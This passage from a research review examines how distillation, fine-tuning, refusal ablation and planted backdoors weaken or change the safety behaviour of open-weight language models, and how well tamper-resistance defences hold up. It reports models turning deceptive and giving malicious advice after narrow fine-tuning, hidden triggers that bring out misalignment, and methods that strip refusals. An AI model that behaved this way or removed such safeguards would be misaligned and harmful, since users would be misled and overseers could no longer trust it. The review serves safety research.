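Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested the second situation in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They paired a larger and a smaller instruct model from each of three families, so teacher and student both had safety training. They distilled on Dolly, the collection of everyday instructions that Qi and colleagues had used, and weighted the reference answers and the teacher's probabilities equally.

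Each student went through the process in two formats. The chat format wraps every prompt in the special markers that normally separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and the plain format leaves them out. The researchers also fine-tuned students on the same data without a teacher. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on two public test sets. All tests used the chat format.

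| Student and test set | Before | Distilled, plain format | Distilled, chat format | Fine-tuned without a teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |
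| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |

Every student distilled in the chat format became less safe on both tests. On two other test sets the loss of safety was smaller, at most about eight percentage points. A safety-trained teacher did not consistently protect the student. In three of the six comparisons, distillation reduced safety slightly less than fine-tuning without a teacher did, and in the other three it reduced safety more, by as much as 17 points. Much of the loss therefore seems to be the usual effect of fine-tuning on Dolly.

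The plain format did less damage in all six rows. As an earlier section described, a model's internal signal of harm is strongest at the chat markers, so training on everyday tasks inside those markers may disturb refusals more. But students also learned less from the plain format. Budathoki and colleagues scored how closely each student's answers matched reference answers, and the plain format lost about half of the improvement for Llama and around four-fifths for Gemma and Qwen.

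To see which side caused the damage, the researchers used the chat format for only the teacher or only the student. They conclude that the student's format matters most, but their figures fit an interaction between the two better. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose by 35 points when both used the chat format, but by only about two when just the student used it and one when just the teacher did.

Kini and colleagues found a much larger fall in safety when they compared instruct models with versions distilled from stronger reasoning models. On a set of adversarial prompts, the instruct models avoided giving a harmful answer 80% of the time, while the distilled ones did so 20% of the time.

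That 60-point gap may include both safety training lost in distillation and safety training the student never received. If a developer distilled into a base model, the student never had the refusal training of the instruct model used for comparison. The same question applies to Halloran's measurements, because DeepSeek's distilled 8B Llama model refused less than half as often as Llama-3.1-8B even before he altered either model.

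### Distilling refusals on purpose

If a student model doesn't learn to refuse from harmless answers, a developer could instead train it on a careful teacher's replies to harmful prompts. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with o1-mini, a closed OpenAI reasoning model. They trained three instruct models on its replies to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around refusals) in ten languages.

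The researchers tested the models on a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts, also in ten languages. Six of those languages did not appear in the training data. GPT-4o judged the answers. They also tested the models on school maths.

| Student | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Maths accuracy before | Maths accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% |
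| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 60.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 92.1% | 87.5% |

The teacher gave harmful answers to only 3.1% of the test prompts, so every student had room to improve, but none did. Llama's change was too small to distinguish from chance across repeated training runs, but its share of safe answers still fell because more of its replies became unusable. Gemma and Qwen declined consistently across runs, though Qwen's decline was only about three points, and GPT-4o's verdicts differed from those of human judges by 4.6% in a sample of 300 replies. The rate of harmful answers also rose in larger models, by 8.4 points for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 6.8 for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and 0.9 for Qwen3-14B.

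One likely cause is that many of the teacher's replies were not plain refusals. Another model classed 57.2% of them as simple refusals and 33.1% as borderline, meaning safe replies that engaged with a dangerous subject, such as a discussion of controversial history or a careful response to an unsafe role-play. A small student might learn from the borderline replies to engage with harmful prompts without learning o1-mini's limits. When the researchers removed these replies, the damage shrank or reversed, and harmful answers became less common in two of the models, but the losses in maths remained.

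This result is in tension with the finding by Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues that tailored safe answers make better safety training than stock refusals. The tailored answers explained the refusal, while some of o1-mini's borderline replies discussed the sensitive material itself. That may account for the difference, but nobody has compared the two kinds of answer directly.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues think forgetting is the most important cause. In their view, the students copied the surface form of o1-mini's refusals and lost some of their own safety training. The fall in maths scores is consistent with that. They also suggest that distillation magnifies a teacher's small weaknesses. A simpler explanation is that the training data may have contained harmful answers, because the researchers did not filter o1-mini's replies. If it complied with 3.1% of the training prompts, as it did in the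 test, the data would have included roughly 870 examples of harmful compliance.

Some independent evidence suggests that students copy errors more readily than good answers. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models on images, audio and text. When a student clearly came to resemble its teacher, it usually matched the teacher's wrong predictions more than its correct ones. They also replaced some teachers with one that gave every answer the same probability, and this replacement often produced the largest improvements, so the benefits of distillation do not always come from what the teacher has learned. The language models in these experiments were tiny and trained on Shakespeare's text, so the pattern may not hold for a chat model learning from o1-mini.

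### A teacher made from the student

Distillation can strengthen refusals when the teacher is an altered copy of the student. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) copied each student model and added the refusal direction, the internal signal described by Arditi and colleagues, to the copy's activity. The copy refused everything, including harmless requests, but it gave a consistent signal about how to refuse.

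The student wrote its own replies to 100 harmful prompts, and training compared its token probabilities with those of the copy. To protect the student's other abilities, the researchers limited the comparison to a set S of 50 tokens. They chose these by finding which tokens became much more likely when they added the refusal direction:

L = sum over tokens v in S of p_s(v) × log(p_s(v) / p_t(v))

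This KL formula weights each token by the student's own probability, unlike the earlier one. The weighting encourages the student to produce one kind of answer that is likely under the teacher, instead of covering everything the teacher might write. This suits refusals, where one clear answer is enough.

The average success rate of harmful prompts across seven test sets fell from 2.87% to 0.91% for Qwen3-4B and from 4.59% to 1.48% for Qwen2.5-7B. It fell less for the Llama models, from 5.26% to 4.06% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 3.75% to 3.54% for Llama-3-8B. Average scores on five tests of general ability changed by less than one point in all four models, while some competing methods lowered them by several points or more.

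All four models already refused most of the test prompts, so the method refined existing safety training. It could not give a student the refusal policy of another company's model, because the teacher's refusals come from the student's own weights. Unlike in the o1-mini experiment, every signal pushed towards refusal, training applied to few tokens, and the student learned from text it had written itself. Any of these differences might explain the different results, but the two experiments do not show which ones do.

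### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the training data may not be enough to tell a developer what a student model might inherit. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, and a student trained only on those numbers came to prefer owls too. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, the training data are visibly bad.

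The effect appears to need a teacher and student that share a starting model. A short calculation suggests why. Let θ be the student's starting weights and θ + d the teacher's, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any text, the teacher's output scores differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is a table of how each score responds to small changes in the weights. If training reduces the squared difference between the scores, one step of size η changes the student's weights by approximately

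η × Jᵀ × J × d

The part of this step that points along d is proportional to the squared length of Jd, which cannot be negative. Training the student to match the teacher on any text, even a list of numbers, therefore never moves it away from the teacher's weights and usually moves it closer, so the trait can transfer too. If the student started from different weights, its parameters do not correspond to the teacher's, so there is no shared d to follow. The calculation holds only for small changes and when the student is trained to match the teacher's scores directly. Training on text alone is a noisier version of the same process.

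König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tried to measure how much safety damage passes this way. They weakened the refusals of two chat models to varying degrees and had each version answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts. They then trained fresh copies of the original models on the answers and gave all the models 100 harmful requests. Their measure of transfer is:

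transfer ratio = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − normal teacher's rate)

All rates are harmful-compliance rates. The control student is a copy trained on the normal teacher's answers. A ratio of 1 would mean the student inherited all of the teacher's damage. The table leaves out the weakest of the five levels, where the teachers had changed too little for the ratio to be meaningful.

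| Weakening of the teacher's refusals | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Ratio | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1% | 2% | – | 4% | 6% | – |
| Mild | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Moderate | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Strong | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Very strong | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

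The Llama student stayed almost as safe as the control until its teacher was complying with nearly every harmful request. The Qwen student inherited about a third of the damage even at the mild level. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 100 test prompts. For example, the 95% range for the most affected Qwen student is about 50% to 69%, which is still far above the control. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's test outputs were garbled, so that row is less reliable than the one above it.

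The experiment does not settle whether the transfer was subliminal. The prompts were harmless, but the researchers filtered the answers only for repetition and failed generation. A teacher with weakened refusals might also give fewer warnings or sound more eager to comply, and a student could learn from these visible differences. The researchers also did not compare these teachers with ones disturbed in a random direction, which would have shown whether the refusal signal in particular was responsible. Either way, the result is worrying for developers because a student can become much less safe by learning from a compromised teacher's answers to ordinary questions, and checking that the questions are harmless would not prevent this.

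A popular ablated model would make a dangerous teacher for another model of the same family. König and colleagues tested only teachers and students that were the same model. They also tested only one round of distillation, so it is unknown whether the damage accumulates when students become teachers.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

What distillation passes on has become part of a political dispute. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

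| Company | Alleged exchanges | Abilities allegedly targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers for reinforcement learning, and replacements for politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use, coordination of tasks |

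Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, request data and technical infrastructure, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. It has not published the underlying records, and it has an interest in the outcome because the three companies are its competitors and it used the accusation to argue for export controls on chips. However, OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distillation, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of trying to illicitly take Claude's capabilities*.

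CyberScoop could not immediately reach the three companies for comment. The Chinese government responded later, after American officials threatened sanctions and accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. The Ministry of Commerce said the accusations "lack any actual evidence", according to a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). The ministry pointed to the very short interval between the release of Chinese and American models and said, without giving examples, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The short interval is weak evidence against the accusation, because distillation's main attraction is its speed.

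On 23 April 2026, the White House addressed the issue in *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models* (NSTM-4), a memorandum signed by Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes his statement that foreign entities based mainly in China are running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, Kratsios said that these campaigns use proxy accounts and jailbreaks, and that the resulting models can perform comparably on selected benchmarks at lower cost. He also warned that distillers can use the process to remove security protocols and mechanisms meant to keep a model ideologically neutral. Defense One (2026) quotes his concession that such models "do not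 replicate the full performance of the original".

The memorandum commits the government to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop defences with them and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible and would authorise sanctions. A later memorandum, reported by Government Executive (2026), directs senior officials to work with companies to protect advanced models from theft and copying, and lists distillation as a concern. A commentary published by Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the campaign against distillation reflects American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models.

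According to the Just Security article, which favours sanctions, the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any company's development work. The bill would require the government to report on this.

### Do models distilled from Claude lack safeguards?

Anthropic claims in its post that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" and, more cautiously, that they are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that American companies build. It cites no test of either claim.

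The weaker claim is well founded. Some of Anthropic's protections, such as detecting misuse and closing accounts, are part of its service, so another company's model cannot inherit them by training on Claude's text. A model could learn to refuse from Claude's text, but the alleged campaigns mostly collected answers about coding, reasoning and tool use, which would contain few refusals. The experiments with harmless data suggest that a model trained on these answers would learn little of Claude's caution and might lose some of its own.

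The stronger claim does not follow, because how often the finished model refuses also depends on its developer's own safety training, which may come after the distillation and so not be weakened by it. Whether Anthropic permitted the distillation makes no technical difference. Budathoki and colleagues distilled openly available models on a public data set, and the student models still became less safe. An American company that distilled its own model on coding answers would face the same problem and would have to do more safety training afterwards.

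Kratsios's reference to jailbreaks could change this assessment. If a distiller tricks a teacher into answering harmful requests and trains a student on the results, the student learns directly to comply with such requests. Anthropic's post does not describe this. Its example prompt is an ordinary request for data analysis, which Anthropic says becomes suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times.

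Subliminal learning probably plays no part in the alleged campaigns. Claude's weights are not public, so the Chinese models would have had different starting points from Claude's. On present evidence, they should not inherit Claude's good dispositions or any hidden flaws that way.

By writing the prompts, a distiller can choose which of a teacher's possible behaviours to pass on. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those topics. A student trained on these answers would learn the political line that DeepSeek asked for, even if Claude would have answered differently without those instructions.

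The security risk comes largely from the skills a model inherits. Gal Elbaz, co-founder of the security company Oligo Security, told CyberScoop that a distiller can use a model's full power because nobody enforces the guardrails on the distiller's side. This concern is most plausible for cyberattacks, since the alleged campaigns targeted coding and tool use. Anthropic also mentions biological weapons, but none of the abilities it lists as targets concerns biology.

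A direct test would train the same model with and without Claude's answers, then give both versions the same safety training. Only the accused companies could easily run it. Outsiders can measure how often a finished model refuses, but they could not tell from a low rate whether distillation, weak safety training or a deliberate choice caused it. The same problem applies to Russian models trained on Chinese models' answers. The developers of the Russian models can also choose the prompts, discard the refusals and add their own safety training.

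## Can modification change more than refusals?

Modification can change how honest a model is and how it treats its users, whether or not it changes what the model refuses. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples has made some models deceptive or malicious on subjects outside those examples, while barely changing how they handle openly harmful requests. Refusal ablation removes refusals with smaller effects on other behaviour. A derivative can also inherit its parent's political line, or harmful behaviour that appears only in certain contexts and that ordinary tests miss.

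### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives examples, including advising users to electrocute themselves and suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data.

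Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and reuses both. In one, the training data paired the same requests with secure code. In the other, the answers contained the same flawed code, but the users had asked for the flaws for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither data set produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that the second did not cause broad misalignment because a well-meaning assistant could have written those answers. If so, what the data imply about the assistant matters more than the flawed code itself.

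The usual test for emergent misalignment asks a model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence; the coherence threshold excludes gibberish. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that in the original study, the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6% rate is the fairer estimate because those questions were not chosen for their answers.

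### Where the behaviour comes from

Training on bad data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code did, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than absurd advice. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also caused misalignment, even though a reward is only a score and contains no example of bad behaviour to copy. This suggests that the model already had some representation of the broader behaviour.

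The researchers broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable theme. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning and strengthened each one to see whether it caused misbehaviour. A "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

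Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers rewards any change that makes those answers more likely. One such change is making the model more likely to imitate a character who would give them, which also brings out that character's other habits.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A developer who starts from a base model would therefore inherit features that can contribute to emergent misalignment along with the model's general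 knowledge. The weakening of helpful features also seems to play a part. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning weakens some features and that restoring certain ones can realign the model.

The character account is incomplete. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) changed the format of the training prompts but not their content, and the effect shrank by 52.5% on average. Two data sets that imply the same bad character can therefore do very different amounts of damage.

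### Which open-weight models are affected

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the code experiment on GPT-4o, where they found the effect again, and on 12 open-weight models. They trained each model on secure code and on insecure code, and counted it as affected only if the insecure version was significantly worse. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B met this standard in both training runs, and three other models met it in one of two. Larger models were more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67), as were models that started out better aligned, although the researchers caution that the second pattern may only reflect sensitivity to fine-tuning in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open-weight models, by Dickson, that found misalignment rates well under 1%.

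Domingues and colleagues found more widespread changes with a broader test. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 sets of bad data and measured eight kinds of behaviour separately, using 3,202 test items. They removed any item on the same subject as the training data, to measure only spread to new subjects. For 12 of the 13 data sets they also trained a control on good answers to the same prompts, and the controls hardly changed.

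They express each change as a share of the room that was left for the behaviour to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived in 60% of test answers before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, the shift would be 50%, because the rate rose by 20 of a possible 40 percentage points. The table shows averages over the 13 data sets, with the change in refusals in percentage points.

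| Model | Average shift, all eight behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 56.5% | 64.1% | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.6% | 44.6% | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.6% | 40.8% | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.0% | 58.7% | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 21.7% | 58.3% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.7% | 33.4% | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.9% | 42.5% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.0 |

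The worst-affected model has only 14 billion parameters, but Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects only above 200 billion. Differences in training data probably explain part of the disagreement. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers on the original eight questions, although it did increase discrimination. These differences are unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, because Schreiber and Goldstein found an even stronger link with model size when they used medical data.

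Some figures in the table need caution. Ministral also lost 6.7 points of general ability, so part of its shift may come from reduced competence. The models already gave deceptive answers in 46% to 70% of cases before fine-tuning, which makes a modest rise look large on this scale. Qwen3.8-27B may have stayed stable because the fine-tuning method could reach only part of its unusual design, not because it was better aligned. Each combination was trained only once.

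### How easily the effect reverses

Wang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment is easy to undo. Retraining on about 120 examples of secure code cut GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1%, and retraining on a similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated good data seems to stop the bad behaviour from spreading without removing the narrow habit that caused it.

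Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw an even faster recovery. After they trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, 40 examples of safe advice sharply reduced its misalignment, and the model stayed well behaved even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the risky advice could misalign the model again. A developer who sees a quick recovery should check that the repair data did more than change the style of the answers.

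Stopping training early may be better than repairing the model afterwards. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and found that the models learned an average of 93% of the task before any misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early could have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. However, the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one under adversarial prompts, so stopping early may only have hidden the problem there.

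### Refusals without honesty, honesty without refusals

Emergent misalignment can leave refusals almost unchanged, so a developer who checks only refusals can miss it. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, the Gemma 3 models became much more deceptive while refusing slightly more often. Rao and colleagues found that their misaligned models answered harmless questions in harmful ways but showed no strong change on a standard test of openly harmful requests.

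A model can lack refusal training without being broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues tested a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse. It scored 7% on their misalignment test because of a few serious but narrow problems, including suggesting suicide to vulnerable users, but it showed no general malice on the other questions. Fine-tuning on bad advice then misaligned it about as much as it did the normal version, so safety training offered no protection against this fine-tuning. With reinforcement learning, however, the helpful-only reasoning models became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained ones.

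Refusal ablation is a cleaner test than fine-tuning because it removes refusals from a finished model without training it on new answers. Halloran found a small but consistent increase in hallucination after ablation. All six ablated models repeated common misconceptions more often than the original models, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The increase was 6.3 to 13.2 points for the models he fine-tuned on partly harmful data.

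Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for changes in attitude after ablation. He gave the same briefings on 60 Polish companies over 18 weeks to a Gemma model, a Qwen model and an ablated version of each, and asked them to predict whether each share price would rise or fall. The original models never refused the task, so any difference between the original and ablated versions was a side effect of the ablation.

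The ablated Gemma predicted a price rise 12.2 percentage points more often than its original, and the ablated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when criticising their own predictions. The ablated Gemma gave slightly lower confidence ratings than its original, while the ablated Qwen gave clearly higher ones. A general loss of ability probably does not explain these shifts, because no version had any real skill at predicting prices and the ablated models still followed the required answer format.

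These changes in optimism and expression are far milder than the malice in emergent misalignment. Fafuła, the sole author, studied two model families and compared each ablated model only with its original. His results therefore do not show whether the refusal signal affects optimism or whether any edit of similar size would do the same. They are still a good reason not to assume that an ablated model differs from the original only in its refusals, especially if it will make decisions.

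Flattery also appears to be separate from refusal. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) adjusted how strongly models try to please the user. Reducing this tendency did not consistently make them better at refusing harmful requests, and increasing it left refusals nearly unchanged.

### Inherited political views

Some Chinese open-weight models avoid or distort subjects that are sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, and models built on them may inherit this behavior. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked models about topics such as Tiananmen Square, Tibet and Xinjiang, and paired each question with a similar one about a Western event. In one model family, refusals of the Chinese questions fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while the answers moved to the top of his scale for steering users towards the official account. A test that counted only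 refusals would have made the models look more open.

Frank screened 46 models and found that the difference between Chinese and Western questions was concentrated in a few of the Chinese models. An earlier screen with eight prompts had suggested a much wider pattern, which disappeared when he used 32. Automatic judges are also unreliable here, since they reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did.

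Frank also tried to end the censorship by removing the internal direction that marks politically sensitive questions, a method similar to refusal ablation. Three of the four models he treated then gave accurate answers. The fourth named the wrong historical events and had a fabrication rate of 72%, apparently because its factual knowledge was entangled with the censorship. One of the four was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, a Western model, so the evidence on censored models comes from only three.

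He also measured the overlap between the political direction and the direction for refusing harmful requests, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The overlap was about 0.05 for models from three laboratories but 0.93 in the early layers of a model from a fourth. A developer could probably remove the political behaviour from the first group without much damage to safety, but in the fourth laboratory's model, removing either behaviour might well remove the other. A direction taken from one model did not work in another, so a developer has to check each parent model separately.

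Retraining is the other way to change a model's politics. In the studies described so far, the only example with safety measurements is ReAligned, the politically retrained Qwen model from Han and Takahashi's survey. Its safety scores barely changed, which is consistent with political behaviour and safety being separate in some models. However, this is only one model, and the safety tests do not measure how much its political answers changed.

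Leaving a parent model's political answers alone is also a choice, because fine-tuning a censored model on programming questions, for example, is unlikely to change its account of Tiananmen Square. Frank's results also suggest that these answers depend on the language of the question, so a developer who adapts such a model to Russian or Persian would have to test them in that language.

### Hidden behaviours

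A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular cue appears in its input. Someone could plant one in an open-weight model before release, and every derivative might then carry it. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt contained one year and vulnerable code when it contained another. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

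Hidden behaviours can also arise unintentionally. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 20% of the mixture was insecure code, both models looked well aligned on the standard questions. But when the instructions asked for answers in a format resembling code, the share of misaligned answers rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. The format triggered the misalignment because it resembled the insecure code in the training data. The researchers call this conditional misalignment.

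The same problem affected one of the original controls. GPT-4.1 had seemed safe after training on insecure code that users requested for teaching, but it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions mentioned a similar educational purpose. GPT-4o did so 0.3% of the time.

Dubiński and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with more training, as a downstream developer might. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Its misalignment fell to almost zero on the standard questions. With the coding cue it was 0.41%, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o, so a developer who did not know the cue would have missed the remaining misalignment. They found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model.

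A rate of 0.41% is only about one answer in 240. But nobody had tried to make this behaviour durable, and someone planting a backdoor would have a reason to. Even if a downstream developer's training data never contain the cue, the backdoor may fade by accident, as refusals do, but the developer cannot count on that.

Looking inside a model might reveal problems that testing its answers misses. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. However, their method compares a model before and after fine-tuning, and a developer who downloads weights that already contain a backdoor has no clean earlier version to compare them with.

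### What "aligned" can mean for a derivative

The behaviours grouped under "aligned" protect different people. Refusals mainly protect outsiders from the user, while honesty protects the user from the model. A derivative that keeps its refusals but becomes deceptive may still turn away a fraudster while misleading an ordinary customer. A model whose refusals have been ablated may answer that customer fairly honestly but also help the fraudster. A censored model may refuse the fraudster and answer the customer honestly, yet still give a student a false account of history.

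Anyone who claims that a derivative is aligned should therefore state the behaviour, language and conditions tested. A parent's safety score covers at most one of these behaviours. A comparison of parent and derivative should also include harmless questions that invite dishonesty and questions that imitate the format of the new training data. Even then, a good result shows only that the derivative behaves well on the cues tested.

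## Can safeguards be built to survive modification?

No safeguard tested by outside researchers has reliably withstood someone who has the weights and wants to remove it. The most durable approach so far is to leave dangerous material out of pretraining, but this only keeps certain knowledge out of the model. Preserving safety training is much easier for a developer who wants to keep it. Recent methods can preserve nearly all of a model's refusals during fine-tuning, or restore some of them afterwards, with little loss of ability.

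Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives changes that other people make to the weights after release. Defences fall into five main types.

| Defence | Who applies it, and when | What it protects | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that anticipates tampering | Upstream developer, before release | Refusals | Later attacks resemble the ones in training |
| Self-destruction | Upstream developer, before release | Refusals, by making harmful fine-tuning ruin the model | The remover uses harmful fine-tuning and needs a capable model |
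| Filtering of pretraining text | Upstream developer, during pretraining | Ignorance of a dangerous subject | Nobody can easily supply the missing knowledge later |
| Safety content in pretraining | Upstream developer, during pretraining | Broad habits, such as honesty and caution | Early habits outlast later training |
| Preservation and repair | Downstream developer, during or after fine-tuning | The parent model's refusals | The downstream developer wants to keep them |

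### Training that anticipates tampering

Ordinary safety training makes a model refuse with its current weights and ignores what happens when someone changes them. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), one of the best-known defences, also trains for the weights the model would have after an attack. At each step, the developer simulates a short burst of harmful fine-tuning and measures how willing the altered copy is to comply. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, set out the objective, which in simplified form is:

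L(θ) = average over simulated attacks a of H(θₐ) + λ × (loss on ordinary tasks)

θ stands for the released weights and θₐ for the weights after attack a. H is high when the attacked model is more likely to give harmful answers than to refuse, and λ sets how much ordinary ability counts. Training searches for weights from which harmful fine-tuning makes little progress.

The average covers only the attacks the developer thought to simulate, so a different attack may succeed. This may help explain why defences tend to do worse when other researchers test them. Papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but Casper and colleagues found that the best ones withstood only several hundred in other researchers' tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure for methods that try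 to make a model unlearn dangerous material.

Hossain and colleagues, whose tests of 21 open-weight models are described earlier, also applied seven defences of this kind to three 8-billion-parameter models. They then searched for the most damaging modifications that preserved general ability, and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 as before. No defence held up against the full set of attacks. TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score after deliberate attacks from 0.85 to 0.79, but had no effect on the other two models. Four defences changed the scores of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B by no more than 0.04.

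The other two defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, badly damaged the Llama models' abilities. Scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 38–46% to 7–9%, about what guessing would give on a test with ten options per question. The models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness after deliberate attacks.

A loss of ability can also make a defence look better than it is. The released version of TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, against 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. A developer is unlikely to release a model this impaired.

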